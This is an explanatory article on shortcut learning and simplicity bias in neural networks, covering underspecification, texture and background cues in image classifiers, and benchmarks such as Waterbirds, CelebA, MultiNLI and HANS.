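# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias: how neural networks choose among features that fit the data

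## What a shortcut is, and two ways to explain it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to base its answers on a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Most work on it concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using examples. A related term, simplicity bias, refers to the tendency of trained networks to settle on functions that are simple by some stated measure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as the same thing, but they can differ, since a shortcut may be complicated and the rule people wanted may be simple.

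A classifier might be trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds using labelled photographs in which most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have trees or grass. It could do well on new photographs from the same collection but label a duck on a lawn a landbird, because its output depends on the background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of this form, Waterbirds, which much later work uses.

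The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that people intend the classifier to use. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in some situations where people will use the classifier. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and does well on data like the training data. Photographs in which background and label agree form the majority groups, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water form the minority groups. Average accuracy can hide errors on the minority groups. If background and label agree in 95 photographs out of 100, a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time but wrong on every photograph in the minority groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the classifier handles worst.

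The bird is a core feature and the water a spurious one because of what people want the classifier for, not because of anything in the pixels, and the training data need not contain that information. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that a preference for colour over shape, a fault in many object classifiers, would be sensible for recognizing traffic signs.

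The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave one name to failures that different fields had described as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds two rival definitions in use: a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The idea of inductive bias is older. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency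 with the examples (quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and Desjardins).

### The functions that fit

A little notation, most of it from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, makes the bird problem exact. The training distribution P is the source of the examples: whatever mixture of birds, cameras and human selection produced the pairs (X, Y) of photograph and label. The function class F holds every function that the network computes under some setting of its weights. For each photograph the network produces a score, say positive for waterbird and negative for landbird. The margin of an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, and it is negative if the network gets the example wrong. A loss ℓ turns this into a penalty that shrinks as the margin grows. The risk of a function f is its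 average penalty over P:

R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Nobody can compute this average exactly, since nobody has all of P. Ordinary training instead uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i). Developers then check the result on held-out data, which are further examples from P not used in training.

Now let R_min be the lowest risk that any function in F reaches, and let ε be a small tolerance. The near-optimal functions form the set

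F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

The members of F* are data-consistent, meaning they fit the training data, and held-out data from the same source, about as well as the best available function. When F* has many members and they disagree on other data, the problem is underspecified. This can happen even with a simple dataset. Geirhos and colleagues describe images of stars and moons in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A classifier can use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, and all three rules solve the problem as posed.

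We cannot use held-out data to choose between the members of F*. Suppose that under P every waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land. The bird rule and the background rule then give the same label to every photograph that P can produce. They give different labels to ducks on lawns, but such photographs have probability zero under P and so don't affect R_P(f). The two rules therefore have equal risk and get the same score on any held-out set drawn from P. A larger held-out set only estimates that risk more precisely.

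Real collections usually contain exceptions to the pattern. If one photograph in a thousand breaks it, a held-out set of a thousand contains about one on which the two rules differ, and a single labelling mistake could cancel its effect on the score. Scoring classifiers only on the exceptions does separate the rules, but that score estimates risk under a different distribution, and someone has to know which photographs are exceptions. Teney and colleagues conclude more generally that, without further assumptions, performance on data from P is no guide to choosing a model for use elsewhere. They measure underspecification as the fraction of the function class, by volume, that belongs to the largest set of functions with low training risk, low validation risk and different predictions on other data.

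### A choice, or no choice

One explanation for why the classifier uses the background starts from F*. Both the bird rule and the background rule are in that set, so the data cannot separate them, but the learner's inductive bias can. Inductive bias covers whatever makes a learner pick one data-consistent function over another. Geirhos and colleagues list four components: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization procedure. For a given dataset, only the architecture, loss function and optimization procedure can break a tie. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same authors, says that since location and shape both fit the stars and moons, there is "no reason to expect the neural network to prefer one over the other". That is true of the data, but a learner may still prefer one of them very reliably, and the interesting work is finding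 out which one and by what mechanism.

The other explanation is that the bird rule was never available to the network. In the pure form of this explanation, called misspecification or non-realizability, F does not contain the intended function, so no amount of data or training would produce it. (Mucsányi and colleagues use "misspecification" for a model's choice of the wrong cue among several that fit, which is closer to the first explanation.) Architecture can remove functions from F, sometimes including the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not by design have used location to tell stars from moons.

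How to repair the classifier depends on which explanation is true. If the network could have learned either rule but training favored the shortcut, adding some photographs of ducks on lawns or changing the training procedure may be enough to make it learn the bird rule instead. If the network cannot compute the bird rule, adding those photographs will mostly raise its training error, and the classifier needs a different network.

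### Four things "available" can mean

"Never available" is too vague to test because it could mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence. The intended function may not be expressible, meaning that no weights compute it. It may be expressible but not learnable, because training does not reach those weights. The trained network may not have encoded any information about the bird. Or it may have encoded that information but not use it to produce the output.

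Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, formally defines a target as expressible within a class F if some f in F agrees with it on every input. The definition is useful only if F is restricted, since the class of all functions contains a correct classifier for every problem. For photographs, it is more reasonable to require agreement on nearly all the inputs that matter. A single set of weights that computes the function is enough to show that it is expressible, whether training found those weights or an engineer wrote them. Showing that a function is not expressible is harder, and the evidence to look for is failure on the training set itself. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports that when the class is too small to contain the target, gradient descent, the standard procedure that lowers the loss by small steps in the weights, does not even reach high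 training accuracy. For birds, this test requires photographs whose backgrounds carry no information, because otherwise the network could reach high training accuracy by using the background.

Even then the answer is uncertain, because training can fail to find a function that the network is able to express. *Mind The Gap* (2025) calls this an expressivity–trainability gap. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd or even. Standard networks can express any parity function at a size proportional to the length of the input, yet *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions in polynomially many steps. This result concerns the hardest targets, and classifying bird species may be nothing like them.

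To test whether a network can learn a feature, we can train the same network by the same procedure on data in which only that feature predicts the label, such as images of birds on randomly chosen backgrounds. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on one feature at a time in this way in *What shapes feature representations?*. If training succeeds, the network can learn the feature from that many examples when nothing else predicts the label. It may still fail to learn the feature when an equally predictive background is present, and the first explanation is about such failures.

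To test whether a network encodes a feature, researchers use a linear probe: they freeze the trained network, record its internal activity on many inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the feature from that activity. The photographs used for the probe must combine birds and backgrounds independently; otherwise the probe can use the background and appear to have found the bird. Success in the last hidden layer is also strong evidence against misspecification. In most classifiers the final layer is itself linear, so replacing it with the probe would give a member of F that computes something close to the intended function. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. The survey also cautions that a more powerful probe may learn the task itself,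 in which case its success doesn't show what the network encodes.

A network uses a feature if its output depends on that feature, which can be tested by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two versions of this test. One alters the core feature, and a model that keeps its score must be relying on something else. The other alters the suspected spurious feature, where a drop in the score suggests that the model relies on it. Other researchers intervene on the network's internal activity. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that such causal interventions, not decoding accuracy, are the right test of use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) recommends testing for both causal effect and decodability, since information can be present in a network without affecting its output, and can affect the output at places where a probe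 hardly detects it.

The first explanation holds in the bird case only if the network can express and learn the bird feature but its output depends on that feature too little. This could be true whether or not the network encodes the bird. Inductive bias might steer training away from the feature from the start, or it might only give the feature too little weight in the final layer.

### When there is no tie to break

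Often some other rule in F does better on P than the bird rule, contrary to what the discussion of ties assumed. When a photograph is blurred or a branch hides half the bird, the background helps to classify it.

Here C is what a photograph shows of the bird, and S is its background. Under the logarithmic loss that classifiers commonly minimize, the lowest risk that any function of C alone can reach is the conditional entropy of the label, H(Y | C). With both features, it is H(Y | C, S). The difference is I(Y; S | C), the information about the label that the background adds to what the bird provides. If this quantity exceeds ε and the network can express the best predictor that uses both features, the intended function falls outside F* even though F contains it. Using the shortcut then lowers the training loss, so ERM is working correctly when it selects a function that does so.

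The amounts need not be small. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, one photograph in ten is too blurred to tell which kind of bird it shows, and the background matches the label in 95% of both blurred and sharp photographs. A rule that uses only the bird is right half the time on the blurred photographs, so it misclassifies 5% of all photographs. A rule that uses the bird in sharp photographs and the background in blurred ones misclassifies 0.5%, and I(Y; S | C) is about 0.07 bits per photograph.

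D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures and distinguish them from underspecification. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, so the best possible predictor under P has to use the ink, although the ink will be missing when the classifier is used to help make the diagnosis.

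Some formal definitions implicitly assume one of the two explanations. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call a feature spurious only if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none in deployment. This definition requires I(Y; S | C) to be positive, so a background that only duplicates a perfectly informative bird does not count as spurious. Li and colleagues require the core feature to match the label on every input, which makes I(Y; S | C) zero and excludes the structural case. A theorem about shortcuts under one definition may therefore not apply under the other.

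D'Amour and colleagues reason that two identically trained networks should have the same defects if the conflict is structural, but can differ if the problem is underspecified, and they tested this prediction in several domains. Differences between such networks are good evidence of underspecification. Agreement is weaker evidence of a structural conflict, because a strong inductive bias would lead every network to the same feature even if others fit the data equally well. The blurred-bird example provides another check. The best predictor in that example uses the background only when the bird does not settle the label, so it classifies a sharp photograph of a duck on a lawn as "waterbird". A classifier that gets this photograph wrong relies on the background more than the training loss justifies, and the cause must lie in the learner or in the limits of F.

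## Texture and background in image classifiers

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet photograph of a cat shows the cat's outline, its fur, and often a sofa or a garden, all of which help to predict the label. To find out which of these features a network uses, researchers have tested networks on images in which texture and shape, or background and object, suggest different labels.

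### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a belief once held by many researchers, that convolutional networks recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They showed networks silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. But the networks might have failed only because such pictures look so unlike photographs. The main experiment therefore used images with natural-looking surfaces, in which the shape came from one class and the texture from another.

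Each test image starts from two others, for example a photograph of a cat on a white background and a close-up of elephant skin. A style-transfer program produces a new image that keeps the contours of the cat but has the surface of the elephant. The classifier has to label this image. The experimenters map its 1,000 classes onto 16 broad ones, such as cat, elephant, car and bottle. "Cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer, and any other answer drops out of the calculation. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that remain:

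shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in this way, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, had a shape bias of 22.1% after ordinary training on ImageNet. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

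The same researchers then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The repainting mostly preserves shape, but texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset had a shape bias of 81%. The training and test images came from different style-transfer methods, so the result does not depend on the artifacts of one method.

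The retrained network also did fairly well on ordinary photographs. The right label was among its five highest-scoring classes for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. The standard network scored only 16.4% on stylized pictures. This comparison is a little unfair, because the stylized training started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

### Removing one cue at a time

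Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the texture in the hybrid images comes with colours and pieces of contour, so an "elephant" answer may not be due to texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gives a network much more texture than shape. People also responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

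In a control experiment in the earlier paper, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's outline with the conflicting texture and left the rest white. The networks' preference for texture became weaker, as the objection about the background predicts, while people still favoured shape. In another control, people told to ignore shape found this very hard. But their difficulty doesn't settle the objection about silhouettes if they chose their answers from the same icons.

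Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its global shape, or overall arrangement. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

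| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Humans keep 76% without local shape. A newer training recipe, with stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and longer training, raises the same architecture's figure from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

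Their own design also has weaknesses. Only 20 people took part, and each saw one of the five versions of a picture, so about four people judged each version. That is still twice as many participants as in the original cue-conflict experiment, and with 800 pictures per condition the gap between 76% and 28% is too large to be due to chance. A more serious weakness is that, for each of 16 categories, the researchers used the 50 photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, adding others by hand where there were too few. Several cues in such photographs probably point to the same category, so removing one does less damage than it would in a typical photograph, and 80% may be too high for ImageNet as a whole. However, a second experiment on five standard datasets, including ImageNet, found the same pattern of large losses from shuffling and small ones from smoothing.

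A more serious problem is that the manipulations differ in strength. The paper's image statistics show that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape signal. We therefore can't conclude from the 80% and 28% figures that local shape matters more to the network than texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Comparing networks and people on the same altered images is safer. The standard ResNet-50 relies on texture more than people do, since smoothing lowers its accuracy by a fifth and theirs by 2%.

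### Preference and reliance

Both sets of results can be right, because one measures preference, which depends on which cue contributes more, and the other measures reliance, which depends on whether the classifier has enough evidence without the cue. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for each class, and that in a photograph of a cat the fur contributes 3 points to "cat" and the outline contributes 2. If we smooth away the fur, "cat" still wins with 2 points. If we replace the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2. This classifier has a shape bias of zero, yet it loses no accuracy when texture is removed. Real networks do more than add, but the argument only requires that either cue be sufficient on its own.

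Conversely, a network may favour shape when shape and texture indicate different classes, yet misclassify an image that has no texture if shape alone does not outweigh the evidence for some other class.

Reliance predicts what happens when a cue is missing, as texture is in a blurred photograph, while preference predicts what happens when a cue points to the wrong class, as the background does when a duck is photographed on a lawn.

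The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with roughly the same statistics everywhere, which can include small shapes, so a picture packed with bottles counts as bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would class the contours of those bottles as local shape. Under either definition, a standard ResNet-50 identifies objects largely from small-scale detail, as networks restricted to small image patches must, and makes less use of the overall arrangement.

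The shape-bias ratio also ignores how often a model recognizes either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, and the other identifies them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first hardly recognizes anything. When real convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could answer with any of their 1,000 classes, they named the shape in 4% of the hybrid images and the texture in 21%, so the ratio was based on only a quarter of their answers. Another problem is that people often disagreed about which texture an image contained.

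Kim and colleagues propose a test that uses separate images for shape and texture and scores a network by how high it ranks the right class. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. But none of the new images put shape and texture in conflict, and the shape images and texture images come from different classes. The 0.49 therefore compares the network's ability to recognize shapes with its ability to recognize textures, and doesn't show which cue it would follow if the two conflicted.

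### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The 2018 figures are for networks now mostly of historical interest. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let distant patches exchange information at every layer. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn by matching images with captions, and often contain a vision transformer.

Architecture alone seems to explain little. In the table above, the ordinary vision transformer resembles the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, while the CLIP model comes close to humans in every column. Kim and colleagues also find a preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images. But two of the three OpenCLIP models show no clear preference on the original cue-conflict images.

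In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured how well models use overall shape, without using images in which shape and texture conflict. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model cannot tell them apart by local texture. A model scores only when it classifies both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time with nine classes. Among the 86 models tested, a ResNet-50 scored 17% and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%. SigLIP, a vision-language model with a transformer of the same type and size, scored 78%, although the two transformers are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76% and 75%). The best models came close to human performance.

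In Doshi and colleagues' comparison, training on stylized images greatly raised the shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. Much of the jump from 22% to 81% in the older result may therefore come from a weaker response to texture, with little improvement in recognizing how parts fit together. The same doubt applies to other methods that researchers judge by cue conflict. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses training images adapted to the way human sight develops, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) adds language to the training signal and reports a marked shift towards shape.

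### Backgrounds

Doshi and colleagues found that models with higher anagram scores also tend to rely more on the object and less on its background, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was only 0.32 for ordinary shape bias. Background is a more clear-cut shortcut than texture, since texture, such as a cat's fur, is at least part of the object.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona give the example of a commercial image tagger that recognized cows in an Alpine pasture but not on a beach. Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on pictures from 10 places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones.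 Each place has its own mix of species, so a network that can recognize the place can use it to help guess the animal.

The background doesn't explain all of that difference. When the researchers cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than twice as high. The box contains some background, and new places also differ in lighting, distance and camera angle. The experiment gives a realistic estimate of how much worse a classifier does at a new site, but it can't isolate the cause.

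Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One test set used backgrounds from pictures of the same class, and the other used backgrounds from pictures of a random class. Both sets have the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

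That difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. For a ResNet-50, it was 6.0 points with the full dataset and 14.3 with the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the full dataset's finer classes or larger number of pictures explained the smaller difference, found no evidence for either, and left the question open.

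They also searched for the worst case, and for 87.5% of the objects they found a background that made the network answer with the background's class. Because they chose these backgrounds deliberately, the figure is weak evidence of how often the network makes this error on ordinary photographs.

Networks can learn to ignore the background. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a normally trained network. It got 15% right when shown only backgrounds, compared with 11% for guessing. However, it was less accurate than the normally trained network on the original photographs. We would expect this if the background adds information about the label, though training on crudely pasted images may also have reduced its accuracy.

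Newer models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into scenes typical of classes that ranged from similar to the object's own to very different. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the best-matched scenes to the worst-matched, and CLIP followed the same trend. The models chose among 1,000 classes, compared with nine in the 2020 work, so the results don't show whether the dependence has grown or shrunk. The study measured mismatch using the final-layer weights of ImageNet classifiers, and distances from a dictionary of word relations produced a different curve. For some scenes, more often those of human environments, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

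Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer. In some errors, the network had encoded the object but did not use it. Many patches carried clear evidence for the right class, but the summary the network uses to classify the image favoured another. The right class was nearly always among the top five in these cases, and a rule that sometimes chose the second-ranked class instead of the first raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to tune it. In most of the extra errors in badly matched scenes, however, the patches showed little sign of the object.

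### One architecture, different training

To explain why ordinary training leads networks to rely on texture, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first checked whether shape is harder to learn. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, once with the shape as the label and once with the texture. The cleanest version used large letters built from small copies of another letter, so both tasks were equally solvable. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Hermann and colleagues infer that the texture bias comes from ImageNet and not from the networks' inductive biases. This inference goes too far because only one cue predicted the label in each run, so the experiment tested whether networks can learn shape, not whether training favours it when texture also predicts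 the label.

They then varied the training on ImageNet itself. The standard procedure trains the network on random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the picture. Small crops often cut off an object's outline but leave its texture intact. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series, they kept random crops but made them larger, distorted colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, and the shape bias reached 62.2%. Replacing convolution with a form of attention lowered the shape bias by only three points, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

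Every ResNet-50 has the same function class F, however it is trained. Since one training recipe leads to a shape bias of about 20% and others to 62% or 81%, the preference for texture can't be due to a missing function. This rules out misspecification, at least for shape as the cue-conflict test defines it. The evidence on ResNet-50 is weaker for overall arrangement, because stylized training did little to raise the anagram score. But the two vision transformers that scored 24% and 78% share an architecture, so misspecification can't explain the lower score there either.

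Networks that classify mainly by texture also contain shape information. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last convolutional layer of a frozen ResNet-50, and the probe identified the shape in 66.2% of the hybrid images, compared with about 6% for guessing. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer depend on such information.

It is less clear whether training was choosing among equally good functions. The ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 62.2% had an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%, against 76.6% for the standard one. It does not count as data-consistent if the tolerance is less than five points, and the standard network's higher accuracy is a good reason for ordinary training to favour that function. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, and the more accurate ones were better at recognizing both shape and texture, so texture seems to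 be worth using. For some classes, texture is close to being the core feature. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) reports that a network modified to favour shape beat the ordinary version by 3 points on sketches, but classified only 45.0% of dog breeds correctly, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary version.

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the usual labels but with the augmentations of SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled pictures. Its shape bias was 40.4%, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary network, but the two had similar ImageNet accuracies of 76.3% and 75.8%. The choice between shape and texture is therefore at least partly underspecified on ImageNet.

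Even this pair does not isolate the learner's inductive bias. Blur, noise and colour distortion make texture less predictive of the label during training, so empirical risk minimization would shift towards shape even if the learner had no inductive bias towards either feature. Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the bias would require training data in which shape and texture predict the label equally well. Nobody knows how well either could predict ImageNet's labels on its own.

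## Datasets built so that more than one feature predicts the label

In some datasets, unlike ImageNet, researchers control how well each feature predicts the label. In a full tie, every feature of interest predicts the label perfectly, so a network can reach zero training error with any one of them. In a near tie, the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for a few training examples, so a network that fits all the examples must either use the core feature or memorize the exceptions.

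### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from a collection of bird photographs that comes with an outline of each bird, and a collection of photographs of places. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The 4,795 training images form four groups:

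| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, and a breakdown in *SAGE* (2026) agrees. Waterbirds are therefore also the rarer class, with 1,113 images against 3,682 of landbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four group sizes but swaps the birds, so that the 56 images show landbirds on water. The 95% figure is true of both versions.

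A rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the training images and wrong on 240. The test set removes this advantage: half of the birds of each kind have land behind them and half have water. If g is a group, n_g the number of test images in it, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the worst-group accuracy of a classifier f is

WGA(f) = min_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} 1[ f(x_i) = y_i ]

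To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land get a weight of only 1.2%.

The standard experiment fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on the Waterbirds dataset. With ordinary training, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

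A network can have low accuracy on a rare group without using a shortcut, for example because there are few examples of that group's class. Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half of the backgrounds matched, so that the background carried no information, and 73.8% when 95% matched. The correlation with the background therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 18 points.

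The same experiments show that the bird is not a perfect feature for this network either. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on birds against plain grey reached 95.5% on its worse class, so it was wrong about as often as the background rule, which fails 5% of the time. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, that some of the birds have the wrong label. Some use of the background can therefore raise average accuracy, as in the earlier example of blurred birds.

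### CelebA, MultiNLI and Colored MNIST

CelebA and MultiNLI are often used alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. Gender is the spurious feature, because 94% of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence, because crowd workers often used words such as "never" and "nothing" to write contradictions.

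The table gives Sagawa and colleagues' results for ordinary training, using a ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. The fourth column is the highest training accuracy that a rule using only the spurious feature could reach, calculated from the group sizes. The MultiNLI group sizes come from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

| | Training examples | Smallest group | Spurious feature alone (%) | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
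|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 95 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 85 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 38 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Waterbirds is the only one of these datasets in which two features predict the label almost equally well. Most women in CelebA have dark hair, so the best guess from gender alone is "dark" for everyone, and the 85% is the share of dark-haired people. Gender still changes the odds, since about 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A network can use this difference when hair colour is hard to judge, and the resulting errors will fall mostly on blond men. The 41.1% may therefore partly reflect a built-in conflict between average accuracy and accuracy on blond men, which can arise without a near tie between features.

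In MultiNLI, only 7% of the second sentences contain one of the negation words, and 76% of those pairs are contradictions. Using negation alone raises accuracy from 33%, which is chance, to 38%. A network must use much more than negation to reach 82.5%, so the benchmark tests whether a network gives a minor clue too much weight.

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Jo and colleagues use a version in which the classifier has to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour correlates with the label. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that reads every digit correctly scores only 75%. In the original 2019 design, colour matches the label on 80 to 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. Colour is therefore the better predictor during training, and a learner that minimizes average loss ought to use it. Jo and colleagues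 report an average accuracy of 12.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 3.4% for ordinary training. These results illustrate what happens when a correlation reverses, but they are poor evidence of a bias in the learner. Several datasets share the name Colored MNIST. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses a version with five classes.

### HANS

Another way to look for a shortcut is to train on an ordinary dataset and test on examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs they generated from templates. HANS tests for three shortcuts. The broadest, lexical overlap, is to treat a sentence as entailing any other sentence made from its words, so that "The doctors visited the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer visited the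 doctors". The other two are narrower versions of this, one limited to unbroken runs of words and the other to complete grammatical phrases.

Among the MultiNLI training pairs to which the lexical overlap rule applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it. The rule therefore fits these pairs almost as well as the intended rule does, though nobody designed the dataset that way and the pairs are a small part of it. Even the exceptions are weak evidence for the intended rule, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, and a network could handle those by learning to label that pattern a contradiction.

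McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The models were almost always right on pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer, but they mostly scored below 10% on pairs where the shortcuts fail, when guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, scores 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

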